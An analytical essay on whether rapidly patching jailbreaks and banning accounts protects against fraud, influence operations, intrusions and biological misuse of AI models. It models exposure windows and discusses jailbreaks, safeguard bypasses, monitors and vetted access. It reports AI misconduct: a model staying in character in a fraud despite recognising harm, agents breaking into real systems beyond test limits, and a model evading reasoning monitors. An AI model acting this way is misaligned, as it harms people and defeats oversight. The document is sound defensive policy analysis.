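A fix after the fact comes too late for many computer intrusions, because an attacker with AI agents can now finish one in a few hours. It may also come too late for biological weapons, because even one success would be unacceptable. It works better against fraud and influence operations, whose damage mostly builds up over weeks, so a late ban still protects later victims.

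In their 2024 proposal, Peng and colleagues expected rapid response to work better when each failure does little damage, because the company can then patch the weakness before the harm adds up. They wrote that rapid response alone may be inadequate if one answer can directly cause great harm. They also thought it mattered a great deal whether an attacker needs to use the jailbroken model for a long time or only for a few exchanges. It also matters what people try first, since someone who uses a new jailbreak to make the model swear may expose the trick before anyone uses it for something dangerous. A company can speed up its own detection and repair, but it has much less influence over how an attack works.

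### A simple model of the window

Let W be the window of exposure, meaning the time the company takes to detect a jailbreak plus the time it takes to repair the safeguard. Let T be the time for which an actor needs the model in order to complete one harm, and let k be the number of actors who have the jailbreak. Then:

harms completed = k × ⌊W / T⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down, because an unfinished harm doesn't count. Suppose ten actors have a jailbreak and the company takes 3 days to close it. If one harm takes 30 days to carry out, nobody finishes, but if it takes 6 hours, each actor completes 12, for a total of 120. The table adds two more values of T and a company that closes the jailbreak faster. All the numbers are illustrative.

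| Time needed for one harm (T) | Harms completed if W is 3 days | Harms completed if W is 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 10 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 120 | 40 |
| 3 hours | 240 | 80 |

A faster response stops every harm that takes two days. It makes no difference to harms that take 30 days, because the slower response already stopped them, and it still lets through 40 harms that take six hours. To stop all 40, the company would have to notice and close the jailbreak in under six hours.

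When a company cannot do that, it has to change k and T by building stronger safeguards in advance. These lower k because fewer people can get past them, and they lengthen T because each attacker must first find a jailbreak. In the public challenge, only four people got answers to all eight chemical-weapons questions, and according to Anthropic they needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. A monitor could have noticed their failed attempts during that time.

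The most important thing the formula leaves out is how bad each harm is, since 120 small frauds are far less serious than one epidemic. It also assumes that everyone starts when the window opens. If the ten actors with six-hour tasks started at random times during the three days, they would complete about 55 harms instead of 120. But k can grow quickly once somebody posts the jailbreak publicly.

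The formula also assigns no value to a half-finished project, but a patient person can keep their notes and continue when the next jailbreak appears. If a strong public jailbreak is available on one day in every five to ten, the most that Anthropic expected, someone who needed 30 days of access would get it in 150 to 300 days. The delay is long, and each return gives the company another chance to catch them, but the project is still possible.

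Finally, T covers only the time when the actor needs the model. A project that takes a year can have a T of one afternoon if the actor gets a complete plan from the model that afternoon. At the extreme, T is close to zero. A commenter on *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses someone who could destroy the universe by snapping their fingers. No amount of surveillance or policing would help against that person, because there would be no time to act on what it found.

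### Fraud and influence operations

The next table applies these ideas to four kinds of misuse. The entries are rough judgements, based mostly on the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Misuse | Time for which the actor needs the model | Damage from one success | What a late fix still protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Days or weeks per victim | One person's money and trust | Everyone the fraud has not yet reached |
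| Influence operation | Weeks or months to build an audience, or hours for an outlet that already has one | Usually small | Later audiences, unless the election is over |
| Intrusion | Hours | An organisation's data, and sometimes its customers' data | The next victims |
| Biological weapon | Unknown: perhaps days for a plan, weeks or months for help in the laboratory | Possibly a very large number of deaths | Later steps, if the actor still needs help with them |

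The dating-app network shows why late action against fraud is still worthwhile. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas on it, and people had to buy in-app coins to keep messaging them. The network reached 25,000 people in two weeks. If they joined at a steady rate, each day of delay exposed about 1,800 more people. A ban on any given day would have protected the next day's 1,800, but it wouldn't have returned anybody's money.

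Detection is the slow part in a case like this. The operators' instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed how the company charged its customers or that it was deceiving them. The stakes of fraud are low on average, but the harm here was not always small. Some users told the personas that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

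Influence operations usually give a company more time to respond, because a new network of fake accounts has no audience. One platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, managed about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Its software made each account behave like a real user for a while before putting it to work, and Anthropic can detect an operation during that preparation. Anthropic closed the Kenyan account that was mass-producing political posts well before the country's 2027 general election. But it acted against the former Sputnik Moldova editor after the vote his articles were meant to influence, when a ban could no longer protect that election.

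An organisation that already has an audience needs much less time to reach people. An employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster used Claude to write screen captions, news tickers and voice-over scripts, and at least one went on air. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, including by FM radio and global television. Reviewing such a text after the fact comes too late to stop the broadcast.

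Some requests in these operations are also dangerous by themselves. The operator at the Central African radio station asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. If Claude had complied, one paragraph might have led to an arrest or a killing, and closing the account a week later wouldn't have helped the person it named. So a company can't decide how much protection a request needs just by sorting misuse into broad types.

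### Intrusions that take a few hours

Anthropic reports how quickly suspected ShinyHunters affiliates carried out several break-ins. In one, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft at a business software company within hours. In another, they started with a single stolen developer token (a credential that software uses to log in) and controlled the victim's entire cloud environment about three hours later. A third group broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. It then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

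By comparison, Anthropic took between one and a half and three hours to train and evaluate a patched classifier in an experiment, not counting any delay in releasing it. Even if the company had noticed the cloud break-in as it began, the patch would have been ready at about the time the attackers took control. Closing an account is quicker, but somebody has to notice the account first.

The simple model exaggerates how many victims a fast attacker can reach. At three hours per break-in, a month of access would allow 240. The French-speaking activist who worked for a month on stolen keys got into at least 14 organisations, or about one every two days. Attackers spend much of their time finding a way in and sorting through what they have stolen, and many attempts fail. At the activist's average pace, three days of access would have meant one or two victims. So rapid response is usually too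 late for the organisation under attack but can still protect most of the ones that would have come next.

Cutting off the model also doesn't remove attackers from a network they have already entered. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials so that they would keep their access when the victim changed the stolen ones. The activist tampered with backups, so a victim who restored an old copy of its systems would have been infected again. Stolen data can't be made private again either. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.

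After noticing an intrusion, an AI company can therefore often help most by warning the victim, who can lock out the attackers and may still have time to respond before they demand a ransom. Anthropic says it contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. Whether a warning comes in time depends on how quickly the company detects the intrusion, and the affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks.

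Companies can still recover from most intrusions by restoring their systems and replacing payment cards, though often at great expense. Relying partly on rapid response to such attacks is therefore tolerable, if unpleasant. It would be less tolerable for attacks on hospitals or power grids, so model providers have to block the most dangerous requests of that kind before the model answers.

### Biological research and the limits of patching

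Anthropic's five biological cases differ in how long the users needed the model. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. In about an hour, a customer of the reseller relay got a complete grant application for research on the smallpox family of viruses, including the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. Any check that ran after Claude answered would have come too late to withhold that application.

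None of this shows that anybody made a weapon. A grant application is the start of years of laboratory work, and the proposed research could also help people design vaccines. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether the research was meant for weapons, but he found it concerning that a military institution was doing experiments that give a virus new or stronger properties. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of US biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read Anthropic's report before publication and said it provided real-world evidence for the worry that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI. Her view seems to rest on the company's description of the cases, since the article mentions only that she reviewed the report.

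Two of the cases, which involved venoms and toxins, show a problem that a faster response wouldn't solve. The researchers were designing new compounds that could become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. There was no jailbreak to detect and no mistake to use in training a patch. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from a region it does not serve, a reason unrelated to whether the science was dangerous. It concluded that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harms when it can't see the user's intent.

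This is one reason Anthropic now restricts biology much more broadly in advance. Anthropic described the extra protections it introduced with Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing weapons. Tests had clearly shown that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out such help from its current models, so it has released its newest ones, most notably Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use queries, those whose answers could serve medicine or a weapon.

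Anthropic has not claimed that these models would enable an attack. It says the evidence is no longer certain and that it is acting out of caution. Under the simple model, this is a sensible way to treat a harm with a short or unknown T and very severe consequences, since waiting for proof would mean waiting for somebody to succeed. But ordinary scientists lose answers that would have been harmless in their hands. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told reporters that the companies are in an uncomfortable position because they make value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight, according to NDTV (2026).

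*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes reducing this problem by giving dual-use answers only to verified users. It argues that a safeguard seeing only the request lacks the context to judge it, and so refuses some legitimate questions and answers some harmful ones. Knowing that the user works in a licensed laboratory supplies part of that context. The proposal is high-level, and the paper does not test how well verification would work. Attackers are already looking for ways round such controls, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

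Restrictions of this kind matter even more for specialised biological models, which work with data such as protein or DNA sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on the controls around them. Its recommendations include tiered access, monitoring by the developer and the ability to withdraw a model found to be hazardous. For AI agents that run experiments, it also recommends that a person approve any safety-critical action beforehand. This pause lengthens T, which gives someone a chance to step in.

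### Does a severe attack take long enough to plan?

Anthropic based its 2025 safeguards on the assumption that an amateur weapon-maker would need the model's help for weeks or months. If that is right, a company that closes jailbreaks within days has plenty of time, which is the main argument for relying on rapid response even in biology.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) allows even more time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, and this one imagines a developer that gives itself a month to respond to a new risk. The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards and that nobody can find a defence against, and concluded that the developer could still keep the risk low by restricting access to the model in time. But the simulation used example values, so it shows how the argument works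 without establishing that a month is short enough. If ten people each needed a jailbroken model for only two days, all ten would finish long before the month was over.

An experiment in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report offers some evidence on how long people need. The company asked 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days. One group of eight used only the internet, another used a model without safeguards, and the third used a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. Biosecurity experts then graded the plans.

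The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic took this as a sign that the jailbreak had badly degraded the model's answers, and warned that other jailbreaks might not. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Participants who used the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups, and they did it in two days. A jailbreak that preserved most of the model's ability could presumably have given the same help in the same time. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, so unless the fix came near the fast end of that range, the plan would already be finished. A good plan is a long way from a virus, but a person can keep it after the jailbreak is blocked.

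Anthropic acknowledges in its report that a non-expert might quickly get a useful plan from the model and then carry it out over a longer period without the model. The company says it has no confident view of how likely this is, and it left such cases out of its main analysis for now. It also says its protection is lower against threats that need little guidance. But it argues that anyone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice than from one short session.

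Rapid response could plausibly work in time against biological misuse, but that depends on which part of the work is hardest. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers to be the most immediate risk from AI in biology. Its examples include searching the literature, reasoning through protocols and troubleshooting. Someone can do the first two before starting experiments, and an AI agent can send dozens of such questions in a few minutes. Troubleshooting has to wait until an experiment fails. If novices mostly fail in the lab, they need the model for months and rapid response has time to work, but if they mostly fail at planning, a jailbreak that lasts a weekend may be enough.

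The assumption also concerns people with a basic scientific education, but the users in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories. They would need fewer answers and could judge for themselves whether an answer was right.

An attack that takes weeks leaves the company no time to respond if detection also takes weeks. The bird-flu researcher had been using Claude for weeks before Anthropic found the activity. The researcher was using two of Anthropic's weakest models, which it guards less closely, so the delay may overstate how long a similar user would go undetected on Fable 5.

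For the most severe harms, finding the person may matter more than fixing the safeguard. Someone with a plan still needs materials, equipment and months of work, so the authorities can intervene even if the company closed the jailbreak too late to withhold the plan. Anthropic's scaling policy lists escalating to law enforcement and keeping the necessary logs, along with patching, as examples of a sufficiently prompt response. Escalation requires the company to know, or be able to find out, who the user is. The bird-flu researcher had signed up with a privacy-focused email service under an automatically generated name and connected through rented servers in the United States.

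## Does the approach hold for far more capable hosted models?

Rapid response alone is unlikely to be enough for far more capable hosted models, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards could do serious damage before anyone notices. It should still be useful as a backup to safeguards that block most misuse in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already use it that way for their most capable models, and they reserve some abilities for vetted users.

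### How capability changes the window

In the simple model of the window of exposure, each of k actors completes ⌊W / T⌋ harms, where W is how long a jailbreak stays open and T is how long an actor needs the model to complete one harm. A more capable model can change k, W and T.

T usually falls, because the model does the same work sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some timings from lab tests. Astra wrote a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It needed 29 hours to break a web browser that lacked some usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It could use up to 64 helper agents, and OpenAI's experts supervised it without giving it ideas. If the provider had cut off an attacker working at this pace after 24 hours, the attacker would have had the operating-system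 exploit but not the browser one. An outsider would also need time to get past Astra's safeguards.

T can also rise, because a capable model takes over work that people used to do themselves. Someone who wants a plan may need the model for an afternoon, while someone whose agents run a whole intrusion needs it until the intrusion is finished. A ban can stop the intrusion partway through, but it can't take back a plan the model has already provided. Some harms also depend on slow steps outside the computer, such as building an audience or growing a virus, and a better model doesn't speed those up much.

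k tends to rise as attacks become cheaper and need less skill. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. One person can also direct several groups of agents at once. If each actor runs m attacks in parallel, the formula becomes:

harms completed = k × m × ⌊W / T⌋

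Better models could shorten both parts of W, detection and repair, but faster repair matters little when detection is slow. If a company takes seven days to notice a jailbreak and two hours to retrain its guard, instant retraining would shorten the window by about 1%.

A more efficient model may also give the provider fewer chances to notice misuse. On tests of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. If a provider had a 5% chance of noticing each suspicious exchange, it would notice at least one in a 40-exchange job 87% of the time. If the same job took only ten exchanges, that would fall to 40%.

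### How quickly cyber abilities are growing

AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. These rates multiply the length by about 2.8 and 5.9 a year, respectively. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off jump.

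AISI also runs simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's results for a newer version about a month later. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten.

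With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but completing Cooling Tower at all was new. Real targets would be harder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In Irregular's tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

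These tests measure what a model can do, and only indirectly how fast it can do it, so they are better evidence that more kinds of attack will become possible than that any given attack will take less time.

### If attacks speed up faster than responses, or the reverse

The number of harms depends on how W changes relative to T. The table follows ten actors who each work on one harm at a time, with W starting at 72 hours and T at 24. In one scenario, T halves at every step while W falls by a quarter. In the other, W halves and T falls by a quarter. All the numbers are illustrative.

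| Step | Attacks speed up faster (W, T in hours) | Harms completed | Responses speed up faster (W, T in hours) | Harms completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 72, 24 | 30 | 72, 24 | 30 |
| 1 | 54, 12 | 40 | 36, 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 40.5, 6 | 60 | 18, 13.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 30.4, 3 | 100 | 9, 10.1 | 0 |

By the end of the first scenario, the company responds more than twice as fast, but the attackers do more than three times as much harm. In the second scenario, attackers also become much faster, but by the last step the company stops all of them before they finish.

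Each extra actor or agent adds to the damage only when the window is longer than the attack. If each actor ran five attacks at once, the last row would show 500 harms in the first scenario and still none in the second.

Public evidence doesn't show which scenario is more likely, because companies don't publish their detection times. In intrusions, attackers already have the advantage, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates needed only hours to break in and used one stolen AI key for weeks.

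### The case against relying on response

Anthropic's own investigators argue that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and they cite GTG-20006's self-repairing malware as an example. Anthropic expects more attackers, from lone individuals to organised groups, to adopt ready-made agent frameworks that automate each stage of an attack.

People may also be too slow to supervise what agents do. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, even though the agents were its own. The delay shows that a company can have full access to the records and still read them too late, though it doesn't measure how well OpenAI monitors its customers. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the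 incident.

OpenAI has since added a monitor that runs alongside Astra when it uses tools, and pauses or ends a conversation if the agent seems to be exceeding the user's instructions. This removes much of the delay because no person has to act first, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can still happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitor also can't link some requests that arrive through OpenAI's API without a conversation identifier, so it can't track the whole task or pause it automatically.

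One person can now do work that used to need a team, which makes operations harder to recognise. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Ordinary software can do that search, but Anthropic says AI makes unfamiliar systems easy to understand, so attackers can exploit many more of the openings they find. Anthropic therefore no longer treats technical sophistication as a reliable clue to who is behind an operation.

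Harmful use also looks more like legitimate work as customers hand larger jobs to agents. A security tester's agent may scan a network, break in and move between machines, much as an intruder's would. OpenAI assesses cyber risk across whole campaigns because a user can cause harm by combining permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products. To do that well, the provider must connect those steps, which resellers, stolen keys and zero data retention make difficult.

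More capable models may also reveal less in their written reasoning, which monitors can read along with their answers. In the dating-app case, Claude sometimes identified a harm in its reasoning but ignored it in its replies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The tests were artificial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Still, the trend makes it risky to build a detection system that depends mainly on reading models' reasoning.

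Finally, account bans don't help when a model causes harm that no user asked for. In a 2026 incident at AISI, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took actions outside the limits of the test, some of them directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In a later simulation, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the components that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, in OpenAI's own earlier tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a setting where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time. Both results can be accurate because the tests differed, but they show why a company's own evaluation is not enough.

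### The case for it

Xander Davies, whose AISI team tests safeguards for most of the leading developers, emphasises that attackers and defenders evolve together. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he describes work with OpenAI and Anthropic in which his team found attacks, reported them and helped fix them. On this view, a company facing stronger attackers needs to adapt faster. The 2024 rapid response paper argued for adaptation on similar grounds.

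Providers of hosted models also have an advantage over makers of security software, because anyone looking for a jailbreak has to send every attempt to the provider. GTG-20006, by contrast, could test its malware on its own machines until nothing detected it. Anthropic describes an unnamed AI company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

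Anthropic had a record of the whole search, but the larger campaign still went ahead. A provider that treated such a burst of failed attempts as a warning could restrict the account before the attacker used the results. Attackers could avoid this by spreading the attempts over thousands of accounts, at some extra cost.

The provider can revoke access quickly once it decides to. Anthropic received the US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, says the company had to disable both models for all customers. After its own incident, AISI stopped all its test runs and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. Neither case involved deciding which customers were malicious, which is usually the harder part.

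OpenAI can act against an account before it is sure of misuse. It trained Astra with a stricter setting that makes the model refuse a wider range of requests, and it applies that setting to accounts it considers higher risk. It can also add monitoring, restrict an account's access to advanced abilities or ask the user to apply for vetted access. A mistaken restriction harms an honest customer less than a mistaken ban, so OpenAI can reasonably restrict an account on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner. This shortens W in the formula for that account without any retraining.

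The provider's best model can also look for weaknesses before attackers do. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for a little over eight days. The attacking systems could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which customers cannot see. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI put fixes in place. Four outside companies could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

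This advantage is real but hard to measure. In spring 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. Astra is a later model with stronger training against jailbreaks, so it may resist such an attack, but past tests give little reason to assume so. The provider keeps its lead only while outsiders lack a comparable model, and AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber ability, a narrower gap than in most of 2025.

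Late detection can still help when the harm is an exploit. If a provider finds that a user has developed one, it can tell the software's maker, who can fix the flaw before the user attacks or before there are more victims. OpenAI did this with the flaws Astra found in testing, but no similar repair exists for a stolen mailbox.

Most of these advantages speed up the response after a provider notices misuse. The case against the approach is mainly about detecting misuse in the first place, so the case for it holds only if monitoring improves too. Providers already scan conversations automatically at a scale no human team could match. According to the update notes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had finished an internal study by April 2026 of how changing its data retention rules would improve its safeguards. Two months later, it introduced 30-day retention for its most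 capable models.

### What companies do with their most capable models

OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety rules. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company would give the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders can apply for wider access through the Daybreak Blue programme.

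The table shows what share of security tasks Astra completed in its standard form and with Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that demonstrates a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The standard safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work, regardless of who asks. Daybreak Blue also raised completion to 100% for finding, analysing and patching flaws. Vetted users still face limits, as Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. Individual members must turn on stronger account security, because an attacker who stole a trusted account would gain its privileges.

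Anthropic says Fable's safeguards leave it with no unique ability to attack computer systems. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, goes only to approved organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that all the organisations approved for the latest version, Mythos 5.1, are in the United States. AISI did not get to test that version before release, so it could not suggest changes in time for the launch.

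Vetted access lowers k, but it makes the remaining misuse harder to spot because nearly everyone in a group of security testers writes exploits. In a programme with 10,000 conversations a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce 10 false alarms a day. If it instead flagged 20% of the testers' legitimate work, reviewers would face 2,000. The provider would do better to check whether users are attacking systems they have permission to test, which requires information about customers' contracts and targets. OpenAI lists use outside an approved scope as one of the risks it plans for.

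Restricted access also has to work, and in Anthropic's contractor incident it failed to protect Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

### What the lack of reported misuse means

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This was presumably the attempt by the Chinese AI company Zhipu to copy Fable's hacking skills. The near-absence of these models has several possible explanations, which have different implications for rapid response.

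The safeguards may have worked. The best evidence is that Zhipu employees switched to other models expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Evidence of an attacker's reasons is unusual. But Zhipu is one company, and it was trying to copy the model, not hack anyone.

Restricted access probably explains most of the result for Mythos. The public cannot use it, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The absence of misuse among a few approved organisations is weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic released the model widely.

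Short exposure matters more for Fable, which was on sale for about two of the nine months that the report covers. Investigations also take time, so if Anthropic typically needed six weeks to find an operation, it would have found only those that began in Fable's first three weeks or so on sale. Several cases in the report, such as the network of fake news sites, went on for at least six weeks.

Anthropic may also have missed operations that used Fable. If there were five notable ones and Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of detecting each, it would have missed all five about 3% of the time. At a 20% chance, it would have missed all five about a third of the time. Anthropic hasn't published its detection rate, and people able to get past Fable's safeguards are probably better than most at hiding.

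The finding is moderate evidence that Fable's safeguards made it less attractive and weak evidence that nobody misused it seriously. It provides little evidence about rapid response, because Anthropic reports no case of catching someone who had bypassed Fable's safeguards for a serious attack. The Amazon researchers' bypass in June tested the response, but they reported a technique and did not attack anyone.

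### When response would be enough, and when it would fail

Rapid response would be enough if the provider could reliably stop an actor before they completed one harm, and if an occasional failure were tolerable. Many frauds and influence operations could meet these conditions even with far more capable models, because winning a victim's trust or building an audience takes time. The provider would have to watch for patterns across accounts and conversations, and actors who returned would have to lose something each time.

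When harm happens faster than the provider can respond, the provider has to rely mainly on prevention. Suppose 100 actors want to misuse a model, each can run three attacks at once, and the window before the provider responds is long enough for ten rounds. With no safeguards, they would complete 3,000 attacks. If safeguards set up in advance stopped 98 of the actors, the remaining two would complete 60. Halving the window would reduce that to 30, which is well worth doing but prevents far fewer attacks than the safeguards did.

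Cyber misuse of Astra and Fable seems to fit this case in late 2026. An exploit can take hours, while detection can take days or weeks, and few people seem able to get past the safeguards. Response still matters because one of those few could publish the jailbreak, which would make k rise sharply.

Rapid response would fail if a single successful attack were unacceptable, if attackers could finish before even an automatic monitor could stop them, or if the work looked legitimate to everyone who could see it, as some dual-use biology already does. The provider would then have to withhold the capability or limit it to people it has good reason to trust. Neither would help for long if attackers could get the same capability without the provider, by stealing the model's parameters or by waiting a few months for an open-weight model to catch up.
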